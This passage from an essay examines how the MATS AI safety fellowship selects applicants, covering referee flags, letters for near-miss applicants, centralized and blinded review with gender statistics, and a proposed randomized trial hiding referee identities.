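That comparison overstates how well the special route did, because the 14 people who took it had an average composite score of 2.55, slightly above the last-stage average, while the 14 in the comparison group averaged 0.06. All last-stage empirical applicants are a fairer benchmark. Streams ranked 19% of them and 36% of the special-route group, though the 95% range for the 36% runs from 16% to 61%. This is weak evidence that a second route can find good people, and it doesn't show how applicants without a referee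 in the field would do.

### Writing letters for strong applicants a program rejects

Some former applicants would like programs to write references for people they nearly admitted. Each reference would describe the person's strengths and weaknesses and explain why they weren't admitted. An outsider who did well on a work test would then have a referee whom other programs know.

Programs have taken small steps in this direction. In 2023, ERA passed some candidates on to other programs, including MATS. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons*, a post by the organizer of a fellowship in Lisbon, recommends a separate rejection letter for near misses. The sample letter tells applicants they were among the strongest, but it is meant to encourage them rather than inform another program. The organizer also acknowledges that someone has to review applications carefully enough to identify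 near misses.

MATS could start with the 63 people on its summer 2026 waitlist. Their letters would take about 32 hours, at half an hour each.

The best evidence for letters like these comes from a very different setting. In *Information Frictions and Skill Signaling in the Youth Labor Market*, Heller and Kessler (2024) studied 43,409 participants in New York City's summer jobs program and gave a random subset of them recommendation letters based on their supervisors' feedback. The letters raised employment the following year by 3 percentage points and total earnings over four years by $1,349 (4.9%). Heller and Kessler found little sign that recipients searched harder for work or became more confident, and suggest that the letters may have helped employers identify good matches. Supervisors only had to fill in an easy survey sent by email, according to NBER's *Letters of Recommendation Improve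 Youth Labor Outcomes* (2022).

Those supervisors had watched the young people work for a summer. A program that rejects someone has seen only an application and perhaps a few hours of testing, so it could say much less in its letter. Employers of young people with short résumés also have less information about applicants than a fellowship with its own tests.

If programs trust each other's letters too much, they may repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose a strong applicant has a 20% chance at each of five programs. The applicant has a 67% chance of getting at least one offer if the programs judge independently, but only a 20% chance if all five follow the first program's judgment. yeedrag benefited from programs disagreeing. Letters would do less harm if they described the applicant's work and left out the program's overall verdict. Even then, programs might start to hold the lack of a letter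 against people who had applied to MATS before.

### Should reviewers see a flag for safety referees?

The unsigned analysis of MATS records, which MATS hasn't confirmed, instead recommends that reviewers in the last stage see a more prominent flag for applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization. Its chapter *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* calls having such a referee the easiest indicator of "is this person in the field?", and its summary repeats the recommendation for the next round. It isn't public whether MATS followed the advice.

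There is a reasonable case for the flag. Reviewers have little time, and the flag could direct them to the references they can interpret best. Streams have also ranked applicants with such referees more often, and fellows who had one got slightly higher ratings from their mentors.

A critic would tell MATS to hide the safety-referee flag, at least until reviewers have scored the work. The main evidence for the flag is that reviewers already favor applicants with a safety referee, which doesn't show that they should. These applicants often have relevant research too, so a reviewer who credits both the research and the flag may count the same experience twice. A hurried reviewer might also treat the flag as praise even when the reference is lukewarm.

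The analysis also seems to apply two standards. It recommends giving the coding test less weight because the test predicts admission but not mentors' ratings. Its chapter *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* says the same objection would apply to safety referees if they predicted selection but not performance. The chapter found that the flag added nothing to reviewers' scores and warns against giving it much weight, but still recommends showing it. This evidence is too weak to support making the flag more prominent.

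To identify calibrated referees, MATS could show reviewers how many people a referee has rated, how generous those ratings were, and how the ones MATS admitted turned out. Few referees would have a long enough record at first. But a machine learning professor could build one too, and a safety researcher who overrates everyone would no longer benefit from their employer's name.

### What happened when MATS centralized its reviews

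MATS's move to central review might have reduced the influence of personal ties. MATS introduced some central review in cohort 9.0 and also partly blinded the process for cohort 10.0, the summer 2026 round. *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis, compares results by gender. The shares of women in the table below come from its counts.

| Cohort | Review | Women, as a share of applicants with recorded gender | Men who passed | Women who passed |
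|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | By each stream | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8.0 | By each stream | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9.0 | Partly central | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10.0 | Central, partly blinded | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

The share of women among applicants was already rising before the change, and blinding reviewers can't directly affect who applies. The applicant pool also grew from 878 to 2,210 over these cohorts, according to the analysis's cross-cohort overview, so wider recruitment could explain the rise.

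Pass rates for men and women stayed close, and the gap of 1.3 percentage points in cohort 10.0 is within the margin of error of about 3 points. Women made up 30% of those who passed in cohort 7.0 and 28% in cohort 10.0, so the growing share of women among applicants didn't lead to a larger share among those who passed. The analysis had to use a proxy for passing in the two earlier cohorts, which makes comparisons over time less reliable. The gender data are also incomplete, covering 107 people who passed in cohort 10.0, though streams ranked 189.

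Even perfect gender data would not directly measure community ties or the range of views among fellows. The change also wasn't a test of hiding references, because reviewers in the last stage could still read them.

It is too early to know whether fully central review chose better fellows. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis, reports no clear improvement after the partial change in cohort 9.0, but its table is a little more encouraging. Mentors' average rating rose from 7.16 in cohort 8.0 to 7.52 in cohort 9.0, and the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 25% to 40%. The rise in the average is probably not just chance, but different mentors or a different rating form could have caused it.

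### A trial that MATS could run

A better test would hide the referee's identity from a randomly chosen half of the reviewers. Two reviewers, one from each half, would score each application in the last stage. Both would read the referee's answers, but only one would see the referee's name and employer. Staff would remove details from the answers that could identify the referee. MATS could do this more easily than most programs because it has a standard reference form, hundreds of applicants in the last stage, and mentors who rate fellows later.

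MATS would first compare the two scores for each applicant. If seeing the referee's name raised scores more for applicants with safety referees than for everyone else, the difference would be the effect of the referee's identity. Suppose 120 of 800 applicants have a safety referee, and the gap between two reviewers' scores typically varies by about 2 points on a 10-point scale. A single round would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.55 points. If MATS had to add a ten-minute review for each applicant, that would take about 133 hours.

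MATS would then need to find out which reviewers chose better fellows. Suppose each half's scores produce a list of 120 people, and 90 names appear on both. MATS would admit those 90 and fill the other 30 places by randomly drawing 15 people from the names unique to each list. Mentors would rate the fellows without knowing which list they came from. After two cohorts, MATS would have 30 fellows unique to each list, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a 0.8-point difference in mentors' ratings.

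Looking only at the disputed choices makes the trial much more practical. If MATS let each half of the reviewers fill half the places, most of their choices would be people both halves liked. If a quarter of the choices differed and those fellows' ratings differed by a point, the averages for the two groups would differ by only a quarter of a point. MATS would need about 600 fellows, or five cohorts, for the same 80% chance of detecting that difference.

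Defenders of calibrated references should expect the reviewers who saw names to choose better fellows, because they knew whose praise to trust. Critics should expect them to choose more insiders but no better fellows. The trial would probably understate the effect of connections, because a reviewer can often guess the referee from a co-author or former employer on the résumé, and MATS can't hide an applicant's identity from a mentor who already knows them. Mentors would also have to let chance decide some of their places, which may be the hardest part to arrange.
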